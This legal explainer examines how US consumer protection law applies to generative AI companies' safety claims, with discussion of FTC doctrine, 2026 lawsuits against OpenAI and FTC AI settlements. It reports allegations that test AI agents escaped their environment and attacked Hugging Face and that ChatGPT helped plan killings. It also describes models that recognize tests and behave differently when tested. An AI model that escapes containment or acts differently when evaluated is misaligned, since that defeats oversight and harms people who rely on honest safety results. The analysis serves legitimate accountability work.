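# Consumer Protection Law and the Safety Claims of Generative AI Companies

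## The statute, the enforcers and the claims AI companies make

US consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead consumers or injure them unfairly. Its main federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Each state has a similar statute, which its attorney general enforces. These laws cover trade in general, and Section 5 does not mention artificial intelligence, but in 2026 enforcers used them against the largest developers of generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Florida, California and a group of other states sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and other firms. Courts have barely begun to decide when a company's statements about the safety of its models break the law, or whether the models'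 unsafe outputs and conduct can also break it.

### The words of Section 5

The U.S. Code declares unlawful "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." The same sentence bans unfair methods of competition, which is a matter for antitrust law. The Act exempts a short list of businesses, including banks, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers, but not AI developers. A nonprofit developer might still argue that the Act doesn't cover it, because the Act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members, as the FTC (2025) notes in an overview of its powers. That argument could matter for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but hardly for OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company beneath it.

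Congress left the words broad on purpose, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co.* (1972). In 1914 the Senate committee that drafted the Act considered listing forbidden practices but decided against it. A representative of Illinois manufacturers had pointed out that there were too many to define, and that businesses could invent new ones even if Congress outlawed twenty by name. The House conference report likewise called definition "an endless task".

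The original Act banned only unfair methods of competition, and the courts at first read that ban narrowly. In *FTC v. Raladam Co.* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the FTC had to show injury to a company's present or potential competitors, so harm to customers was not enough. Three years later, in *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, the Court upheld an order against a candy maker whose penny packs tempted children to accept less and poorer candy in the hope of a prize. Any competitor could have copied the scheme, but it exploited buyers who were "unable to protect themselves". Congress confirmed this wider reading in 1938, when the Wheeler-Lea amendment banned unfair or deceptive acts or practices and gave injured consumers the same protection as injured merchants.

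The FTC's authority is broad, but the agency must still give reasons for its orders. In the trading stamp case, the Court agreed that the FTC could protect consumers without finding an antitrust violation, but it refused to uphold the order because the FTC's opinion had defended it only in antitrust terms. Businesses also complained that they could not tell what "unfair" meant. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC conceded that the uncertainty had been "honestly troublesome for some businesses" and set out a narrower test, which Congress later wrote into the Act.

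A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something that bears on their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Both definitions contain the word "likely", so the FTC does not need an injured plaintiff. By contrast, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant's carelessness injured them, and a person who sues under product liability must show that a defective product did. The FTC accepted in its 1980 letter that "a significant risk of concrete harm" can be injury enough. An enforcer usually does not have to prove intent either, which is also true of negligence but not of fraud. Under the common law, according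 to Open Casebook, a cheated buyer had to prove that the seller knowingly lied in order to defraud, and that the buyer relied on the lie and lost by it. The state statutes freed attorneys general from proving intent or reliance. The usual remedy is an order to stop, which governs the company's later conduct, whereas damages compensate for a past injury. People whom a chatbot has harmed therefore still have good reason to bring their own negligence claims. A state can also plead several theories together. Florida's suit against OpenAI joins a consumer protection claim to claims of public nuisance and breach of a duty of care, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by a privacy advocacy group that supports the suit.

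### Who can enforce it

*Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced* explains that the federal Act is purely civil and that only the government can enforce it. A customer who thinks an AI company has broken Section 5 can therefore complain to the FTC but cannot sue under the Act.

The FTC is also less independent than it was. Since 1914, Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without cause. The agency's choice of AI cases is now likely to follow the president's priorities more closely. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, already co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force.

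State attorneys general answer to different voters and work under different statutes. Many of those statutes date from the consumer movement that began in the mid-1960s, and apparently no two are identical (*Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*). Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, compared all fifty states' laws for the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that favors stronger laws. At that time, seven states had no broad ban on unfair practices. Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming let the state act only on proof that the business had acted knowingly or intentionally. Most states allowed civil penalties, ranging from $1,000 to $50,000. Legislatures have since changed some of these rules, but the laws still differ, so an AI company that sells the same chatbot everywhere faces a different law in each state. Attorneys general reduce this problem by acting jointly, which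 Stempson (2021), in *Consumer Protection*, describes as common in fields from health care to privacy.

Consumers can also sue under state law. Carter found that every state allowed such suits in some form, though often with conditions that would matter in an AI case. Twenty-one states did not let consumers sue over intangible injuries, such as an invasion of privacy, and seven required consumers to show that the practice affected the public at large or happened regularly. The sums recovered can be small. In Colorado, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a consumer who proves a deceptive trade practice may recover actual losses or $500, whichever is greater, and three times the losses if there is clear and convincing evidence of bad faith.

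In December 2025 New York extended its consumer protection statute to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, but gave the new powers only to the attorney general, according to *Raising the Bar* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. A New Yorker who was harmed by a chatbot but not misled would have to rely on the attorney general or another area of law.

### From investigation to order

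An FTC case begins with an investigation, which the agency normally keeps confidential. In consumer protection matters, its staff rely on the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers. A company that objects can petition the Commission to limit or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

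The FTC confirmed its AI investigation on September 30, 2026, after opening it that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On October 14 the agency sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies. Those details come from one unnamed source, though CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also reported the demands. FTC staff could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told the public with what it knew at the time.

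If the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may then settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order and gives up its right to go to court but admits no liability. The FTC takes public comments for 30 days before it decides whether to make the order final. A company that contests the complaint goes to trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the Commission that issued the complaint. The company can go to a federal court of appeals only after the Commission rules, and the court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them. The FTC can also bypass its own tribunal and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

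Most companies settle, partly because of the procedure. A trial exposes internal records to scrutiny and executives to questioning, and the first appeal goes to commissioners who have already found reason to believe the charges. Settling looks easier by comparison, because a first violation of Section 5 ordinarily carries no civil penalty. But a company that later breaks a final order owes a penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. Settling also gives the FTC enforceable terms without the risk of losing in court.

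The result is a body of law with few rulings. A consent order binds the company that signed it, but no judge has ruled on the legal theory behind it. Under the Act, the FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the same practice after a fully litigated administrative case, but not after a settlement. Lawyers advise AI companies on what the FTC "requires", but much of that advice comes from complaints that nobody contested.

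State cases go through the ordinary state courts and can move quickly. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which it can do without an earlier order.

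### What an enforcer can aim at

An enforcer can challenge what an AI company says about its model, what the model outputs, or how the company builds and tests it. The 2026 suits include an example of each, though all are only allegations so far.

Florida's suit alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings. The marketing claim depends on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was likely to mislead. If OpenAI had made no promise, a federal enforcer with the same facts would have to show that releasing a product with such outputs was unfair, which requires proving likely injury and weighing it against the product's benefits.

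California's suit concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the state, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of that environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The models were experimental and OpenAI was not selling them, so testing them was not an ordinary consumer transaction. Perhaps for that reason, California also alleges that OpenAI had made misleading assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has said it is building more isolated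 test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

An assurance of this kind makes an enforcer's job easier because a court can determine from documents whether the company did what it said it was doing. The court does not have to decide whether a test environment was secure enough, a technical question on which experts may disagree.

### Where safety claims appear

A safety claim is any public statement by an AI company about how safe its model is or how the company tests or controls it. These statements range from advertising lines to technical reports, and they reach different readers.

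| Where the claim appears | What it usually contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements and product pages | Short, general assurances | People deciding whether to use the product |
| Pages for parents | Age limits, parental controls, protections for minors | Parents deciding whether a child may use it |
| System cards, which developers publish with a model | Test results, known risks, safeguards | Researchers, business customers, journalists |
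| Safety frameworks, a developer's policies on severe risks | Risk thresholds and what the developer will do when a model reaches one | Regulators, researchers, policy specialists |
| Blog posts and incident reports | New safeguards, or an account of what went wrong | Users, business customers, the press |
| Testimony | Answers to lawmakers' questions | Lawmakers, and the public through news reports |

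A claim's audience matters because the deception test depends on how a reasonable consumer would interpret the claim in the circumstances, and a parent and a security engineer will interpret it differently. The claims that most people see tend to be the least precise. An advertisement may reach millions of people but contain nothing definite enough to prove false. A system card may give a test result that anyone with the underlying records can check, but few subscribers open one. A company could argue that a document written for researchers is not a representation to consumers. An enforcer could reply that businesses read system cards before buying access to a model, and that journalists report the main findings to the public.

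Safety frameworks are also difficult to assess because they are largely promises about the future. A company can publish one in good faith and depart from it a year later under competitive pressure. The enforcer then has to decide whether the statement misled anyone when it was first published, or only because the company kept displaying it. California makes a similar argument against OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that safeguards were in place.

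A company can make a claim without stating it. In a proposed policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, the FTC (2026) refers to "explicit and implicit representations" about the tasks for which an AI system is suitable. The proposal concerns objectivity and accuracy, and the FTC issued it for comment rather than adopting it. But the same reasoning could apply to safety. A company that offers a chatbot to thirteen-year-olds may be implying to their parents that it is suitable for that age, even if the product page doesn't say so.

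## When a safety claim is deceptive

The FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a policy statement that explains when a claim is likely to mislead, whose interpretation of it counts, and what makes it material. Two commissioners dissented, and the statement does not bind courts, but Fair (2019) reports that a federal appeals court later cited it with approval. Lawyers still rely on it in disputes about AI.

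### Statements, half-truths and silence

A company makes an express claim when it states something outright, so the words themselves establish the meaning. An implied claim is one that consumers infer from the wording and its setting. The label on Listerine mouthwash, for example, put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the label implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. A chatbot company could similarly imply that its product is safe for children by putting a sentence about its content filters beside a photograph of a child doing homework.

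If the implied message isn't plain from the advertisement, the FTC needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers receive it. That can be a survey, expert testimony or a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they understood it to mean. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) criticized the agency for neglecting this step in its proposal on steered AI outputs. The FTC had quoted marketing from several companies and inferred a single promise by the whole industry. Its staff had earlier sought better evidence from OpenAI. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, their demand covered any research on how consumers understood the company's products.

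A plain denial requires less proof. In 2021 Meta's head of safety told Congress, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." Twenty-nine states later sued under their consumer protection laws, and Meta argued that they had no surveys showing that such statements were misleading. The judge rejected this argument in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), reasoning that if Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive, the statements were misleading on their face. Meta also argued that the standard diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction. The judge replied that the statements did not refer to a diagnosis, and that a jury could reasonably take them as denials that the design made teenagers use the platforms compulsively. An AI company that defended the word "safe" with a technical definition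 from its own research papers would probably get a similar answer.

A statement can also mislead by leaving something out. In a half-truth, what the company says is accurate, but it omits a fact that consumers need to understand the statement correctly. In a pure omission, the company says nothing about the subject. Silence can still be deceptive if the sale itself creates an expectation. The FTC's view is that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who knows it is not must disclose that.

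The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even where the missing information would have helped buyers. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Similarly, if a chatbot company does not disclose a bad test result, an enforcer has to identify a user expectation that the result contradicts. Otherwise, it must argue that withholding the result was unfair.

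A later repair does not prove that an earlier claim was false. In July 2026, a federal judge in California considered a suit against a car seat maker that had recalled and redesigned defective seats. The judge held that the recall and redesign did not support the claim that the company had misrepresented the seats' safety, but allowed the claims about omissions to go ahead (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses False Advertising Claims In Car Seat Suit, Allows Omission Claims*, 2026). AI companies constantly change their models' safeguards, often after an incident. An enforcer who points to such a change still has to show what the company claimed, or failed to disclose, beforehand.

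### How a reasonable consumer would take it

A company isn't liable for every misunderstanding. In a 1963 decision, the FTC remarked that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that this doesn't make the name deceptive. But a claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most consumers read it differently. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

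When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. It allows for the inexperience of children and the hopes of terminally ill people, and it expects doctors to read a drug advertisement with professional knowledge.

The FTC also judges an advertisement by its net impression, or overall message, rather than by each sentence separately. A disclaimer therefore works only if consumers are likely to see it, understand it and connect it with the claim. In a case against the grocer Giant Food, the FTC found that hardly anyone would read the fine print. In a case about a contest, however, it accepted that the text of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter. A disclaimer can also fail because the advertisement contradicts it. Listerine's maker admitted that its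 product did not absolutely prevent colds, but then promised fewer of them. The FTC once ruled that no wording could correct the slogan "Instant Tax Refund", but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling.

The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and several competitors already warn that outputs may be inaccurate, and the International Center for Law & Economics argues that the FTC may therefore have little basis for accusing them of promising accuracy. That argument is reasonable for accuracy but weaker for safety. A parent warned that a chatbot may get facts wrong would not learn that it may encourage a suicidal teenager. Many users also never open the terms, so a short, specific warning on the screen during the conversation would be much more likely to change what they believe.

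Some claims are too vague or exaggerated for consumers to take seriously. Lawyers call these claims puffery, and the FTC generally does not pursue them. Sayyed counts slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. Whether a claim is puffery depends on context. The FTC refused to excuse a seller that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase gave buyers more confidence in the other exaggerated claims around it. Opinions are also lawful if consumers understand their source and limits, but a company can be liable if it doesn't honestly hold the opinion or if consumers reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

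Investors' lawsuits over AI claims show how unpredictable this boundary is. A federal court in California dismissed one because the company's statements were forward-looking or puffery, according to the National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge ruled against a defendant that had presented its AI as a working product to attract investment. Law360 (2026) describes a case over self-driving cars in which technical claims survived a motion to dismiss because the court felt unable to judge them without evidence, but plain-English versions of the same claims did not survive. If consumer protection courts follow this pattern, a company will run more risk by citing a named safety benchmark than by calling its model "safe", even though the benchmark is more informative.

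### Why safety claims are usually material

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to promote a feature it thinks buyers don't care about. It also considers claims material if they significantly involve health or safety. In a case about Firestone's tires, it described safety as "an issue of great significance to consumers" and demanded scrupulous accuracy. A company may offer evidence against the presumption, so an AI developer could try to show that people choose chatbots for their price and ability and ignore safety. However, an expert for the states suing Meta argued that people are especially likely to rely on what a company says about safety when its product is too technical for them to check.

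Materiality also explains why the FTC doesn't have to prove actual injury. In its view, a consumer who would have chosen differently without the deception has already suffered an injury. A parent who picks one chatbot over another because of a false safety claim does not get what the company promised, even if the child is never harmed.

A safety claim can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to deceive, because the test concerns what consumers are likely to believe, and an honest mistake can mislead them as much as a lie. Evidence of intent still helps an enforcer, because the FTC presumes that an implied message the company intended is both a reasonable reading of the advertisement and material. Some state laws require more of the enforcer. Meta argued that thirteen of the states suing it required some form of knowledge, and the states answered with internal emails about compulsive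 use that had gone to the executives who made the public statements. Safety researchers at AI companies write many such messages, so enforcers could have plenty of this kind of evidence.

### What a company must know before it speaks

Instead of proving a safety claim false, an enforcer can sometimes show that the company lacked substantiation, meaning a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. This rule comes from a 1972 case in which Pfizer had advertised that a sunburn product would anesthetize nerves in sensitive skin. The FTC declared that the company needed support for the claim in advance, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert explains. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the FTC warned that an unsupported claim would violate Section 5 whether or not it was true.

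Any objective claim about a product implies that the company has grounds for it. A company that is only guessing therefore misleads consumers, even if the guess turns out to be right. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC explained how much support a company needs. If a company advertises that "tests prove" a claim, it must have at least those tests. If the advertisement does not indicate a level of support, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

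For AI safety claims, some of these factors support requiring strong evidence and others support requiring less. A false claim about how a chatbot responds to suicidal users could lead to deaths, which justifies a demand for strong evidence. Running thousands of automated test conversations is cheap for a large developer, so it has little excuse for skipping them. But a long study of real teenagers would be slow and ethically difficult, and experts don't yet agree on how much testing is enough. The FTC might reasonably expect extensive automated tests for almost any safety claim, and studies of users only for claims about effects on people.

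A company must also have its evidence before it makes a claim. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the original support was, or how broad an order should be, but later evidence does not excuse a company that had no reasonable basis at the time. An AI company that launches a model with a safety claim on Monday and finishes the tests on Friday has broken this rule, even if the model passes.

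### What safety tests can support

A safety test samples a model's behavior. Suppose a company runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no harmful answers. Even if those conversations were a random sample of real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over a million conversations, that would mean up to about 3,000 harmful answers. The result would support a claim that harmful answers were rare, but not a claim that they never occurred.

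Tests are rarely a random sample of real use. Testers often write short prompts, but a troubled user may talk to a chatbot for hours, and safeguards that work in the first few messages may fail later. A determined user keeps rewording a request until something works. The company may also change the model, its instructions or its filters after the test. A test result is good evidence for a claim about the conditions tested, but weaker evidence the further the claim extends beyond them.

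Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognized the test, its score is accurate for the test but misleading about ordinary use. Testers can make their scenarios resemble real conversations, check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and compare the results with the model's behavior after release. Each check has limits. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and monitoring after release comes too late to support a claim made at launch.

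Researchers haven't solved the problem of models recognizing tests, but it still has a legal consequence. If a company's staff report that a model often recognizes their tests, and the company then advertises the scores as a guide to everyday behavior, it omits a fact that changes what the scores mean. An enforcer could call that a half-truth and argue that the company no longer had a reasonable basis for the claim about everyday behavior. The company could avoid this by describing what it tested and saying, wherever it presents the scores, that the model may have recognized the tests.

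General claims such as "our model is safe" are difficult to substantiate if consumers take them literally. A company can more easily support a specific claim, such as that its model refused a stated share of a described set of requests or performed better than the previous model on the same test.

### Five invented statements

Suppose that a company sells a chatbot and makes the following statements about it. The statements and the records are invented.

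| Statement | Where it appears | What the company's records show |
|---|---|---|
| "Our safest model yet" | Television advertisement | The previous model gave fewer harmful answers in the company's own tests |
| "Refuses 98% of dangerous requests" | Product page | The model refused 490 of 500 single requests in English, but only 70% of similar requests late in long conversations |
| "Tested by outside experts before release" | Blog post | Experts spent three days with an earlier version and found a serious flaw, which the company did not fix |
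| "Suitable for teenagers" | Page for parents | The company tested the model only on conversations typical of adults |
| "We will not deploy a model above our high-risk threshold without safeguards" | Safety framework | The company meant it, but ten months later it deployed such a model before the safeguards were ready |

The claim "our safest model yet" can be deceptive even though it sounds like puffery, because it compares the model with earlier ones that the company has also tested. If an older model did better in those tests, an enforcer has a reasonable case that the claim is false. Without such results, the case would be weak. The company's best defense would be that "safest" covers several qualities and that the new model improved on others, such as resistance to hacking. That defense fails if a significant minority of reasonable viewers took the advertisement to mean fewer harmful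 answers.

The refusal rate is the easiest claim to challenge. It is express and specific, and because it concerns safety, the FTC would presume it material. The rate is accurate for the 500 requests in the test, but the product page doesn't mention the test's limits. A reasonable reader would therefore assume that the figure describes normal use, including long conversations, which the company knows is false. A footnote in the system card would not correct this, but a sentence beside the figure could, if it described the test and gave the lower rate for long conversations.

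"Tested by outside experts before release" is literally true. But a reader would naturally assume that the experts tested the version now on sale, and they did not. Many readers would also assume that the company had fixed any serious flaw the experts found, though an enforcer might need a copy test to prove that readers take the statement this way. On these facts, the statement is probably deceptive. If the experts had tested the final version and found nothing serious, the statement would probably be lawful even though they spent only three days testing, unless consumers took it to mean that the experts had approved the model.

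Parents are likely to assume that a company calling its product "suitable for teenagers" has checked, even if the phrase looks like an opinion. This company has not, so the claim lacks a reasonable basis. An enforcer could act on it without finding an injured teenager, and good results from a later test would not remove the violation. To support the claim, the company would at least need the judgment of people who understand adolescents and tests based on the conversations teenagers actually have, including long ones about self-harm and eating disorders.

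The promise about deployment was not deceptive when the company published it, because the company intended to keep it. It became misleading when the company deployed the model and left the promise on its website, since the framework then gave readers a false account of the company's current practice. The claim is actionable on these facts, although the company could dispute whether it mattered to consumers.

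### Promises, expert readers and hedged claims

The FTC has long treated some broken promises as deceptive. It acted against a seller that guaranteed prompt delivery and repeatedly failed to provide it. Compliance with a safety framework is harder to check than whether a parcel has arrived. The framework may promise "appropriate" safeguards, which leaves the company to decide what is appropriate, and it may reserve the company's right to change the policy. If a company announces a change before it acts, an enforcer will struggle to show deception, at least toward new customers. The case is much stronger if the company changes its practice without telling anyone. A framework that a company never intended to follow is deceptive from the start, but proving the company's intent would usually require internal documents.

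Companies may also reply that they were describing a policy rather than its results. For example, MLex reported that Meta planned to argue that a disputed statement by its head of safety, Antigone Davis, had accurately cited its formal age limit, and that she had acknowledged at the same hearing that children under 13 were using its apps. An AI company could similarly say that its framework described rules and did not guarantee compliance. That reading seems strained, because most people who hear that a company has a rule against something assume that the company generally follows it.

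Safety claims are also harder to assess when their main readers are businesses or officials. The FTC would judge a claim made to business customers by what a reasonable business buyer would understand. Such a buyer may know that a benchmark score has limits, but it can't discover results the developer has withheld. Statements to officials are less clearly connected to a sale, and the law gives some protection to companies that petition the government. Meta invoked this protection for its testimony to Congress, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the claims on that ground because the states had evidence that Meta repeated the same messages to the public. The court also allowed claims based on calls with investors, since the press reports widely on them, but Meta could still argue at trial that these statements were not directed at consumers.

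The order did not find any particular statement deceptive, because neither side had given the judge a full list of the statements in dispute. The case went to trial in August 2026, and Meta settled soon after it began, before any final ruling, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The judge approved the settlement on August 26, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). In New Mexico's separate case, a jury considered specific statements about safety by Davis and two other executives. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children. The penalty was $375 million, according to Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The verdict rests on New Mexico law and concerns social media, but it suggests that jurors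 are willing to treat executives' remarks about safety as claims to consumers.

A deception claim based on an AI company's safety framework is weak if the company gives the framework only to regulators. The claim is stronger if the company promotes the framework in blog posts and interviews or uses it to win customers.

Developers often publish a cautious system card and a much bolder advertisement for the same model. In the card, a company may report that safeguards weaken in long conversations, while in the advertisement it promises help that is "safe, day or night". Although the company would argue that it disclosed the risk, a disclosure in the card doesn't correct a false impression created by the advertisement, which consumers see first and may be all they read. Under the FTC's statement, a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A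 business customer that studied the card before signing a contract would have a weaker complaint than a subscriber who saw only the advertisement.

The system card may also help the enforcer, because it shows what the company knew when it ran the advertisement. This gives companies a reason to publish less, which would hurt researchers and careful buyers. But publishing less offers limited protection, since the FTC can demand the internal test results anyway. A company that has already written an honest card would do better to make its advertisements match it.

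## What the cases on AI performance claims established

Between 2024 and 2026, the FTC settled with several companies that it accused of exaggerating what their AI products could do. None was a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models). But they had made claims about accuracy, bias, testing and weapons detection, and the FTC asked whether each claim was true and whether the company had a reasonable basis for it. These cases are the best available guide to the evidence the agency would expect behind a safety claim.

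### A robot lawyer and a weapons scanner

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which it claimed could write "ironclad" demand letters and prepare lawsuits for small claims court. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, when a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the service asked for a short phrase describing the incident, gave the same irrelevant reply to anything the customer added, and then produced a half-page letter. The service used ChatGPT, but no part of it had been trained on a complete and current collection of US laws and court decisions. DoNotPay's staff had not tested most of the legal features, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. Its website also carried a quotation comparing the robot favorably with human lawyers, which it credited to the Los Angeles Times but which a high school student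 had written for a site where the newspaper hosts young people's work.

The FTC's final order in January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to email people who had signed up from 2021 to 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming, without competent and reliable evidence, that its service works like a human lawyer or a professional in any other field. Because the FTC counted medical and psychological services among the professions, the order would apply if DoNotPay began selling an AI therapist.

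Evolv Technologies, whose AI weapons scanners were used in more than 800 schools, made claims that were closer to safety. The FTC alleged that the company had promised its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Any detector has this trade-off, including the filters that block dangerous requests to a chatbot. A stricter setting catches more threats but also stops more harmless items or requests. A company that advertises a high detection rate and few false alarms therefore needs evidence that it achieves both at the same setting.

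The FTC's second charge against Evolv concerned a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which the company had cited as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the allegations that Evolv helped the center design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. An AI developer that calls an outside evaluation of its model independent could face the same charge if it chose the tasks or edited the results. Paying for the evaluation would probably not be enough to support the charge if the developer disclosed the payment and did not alter the findings.

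Evolv paid nothing under the court order that the parties proposed in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), but it must have evidence for any claim about how well its products detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms, or what tests have found. It also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days could not cancel, presumably because they had seen how the machines performed. Ferguson supported the cancellation right but thought it was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, voted against that part.

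### Claims about bias, compliance and eavesdropping

IntelliVision advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces and that nobody could fool it with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claims about bias, accuracy and spoofing, and that its claim about training was false. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the images came from only about 100,000 people and that tests by NIST, the US standards agency, undermined the claims. A claim of zero bias is especially risky because a single reliable measurement of a difference between groups can refute it. A promise that a chatbot will never produce a certain kind of answer is risky for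 the same reason, since one such answer can refute it.

Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reported that IntelliVision needs "competent and reliable testing" before it makes claims about accuracy or bias again. The company paid no money under the FTC's order, which became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years.

The software company accessiBe claimed that its plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. It said that one line of code would satisfy 30% of the requirements immediately and that AI would meet the rest within 48 hours. The FTC alleged that the plug-in failed to fix basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images, according to Hunton's *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million for Falsely Touting Capabilities*. The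 FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its ties to the reviewers. The company had to pay $1 million and stop making misleading claims.

In the most recent of these cases, Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold local businesses a service called Active Listening. They said it used AI to detect relevant conversations through people's phones, televisions and speakers, and then targeted ads at those people. The firms were actually buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a markup, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. The FTC's orders, which became final on August 26, 2026, prohibit the firms from repeating such misrepresentations. Cox must pay $880,000, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026),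 and the three firms together must pay $930,000.

### How Workado arrived at 98 percent

The case against Workado is the most useful for analyzing AI safety claims, because the company had a real test result but used it to support a claim the test did not cover. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and said it worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

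According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway developed the model inside Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, tested it on texts kept out of the training data, and published the results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic writing. On a mix of non-academic human and AI-written text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

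The training data explain much of this gap. A detector learns whatever features separate the two groups in its training examples. Research abstracts are short, formal and similar in structure, so a feature that identifies an abstract written by ChatGPT may not appear in an advertisement written by ChatGPT. The students had also used no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4, whose writing may have different features. Workado never tested the tool on the kind of writing its customers submitted. It also falsely told them that the tool had learned from blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries, which would have reassured a customer who wondered whether the figure applied to marketing copy.

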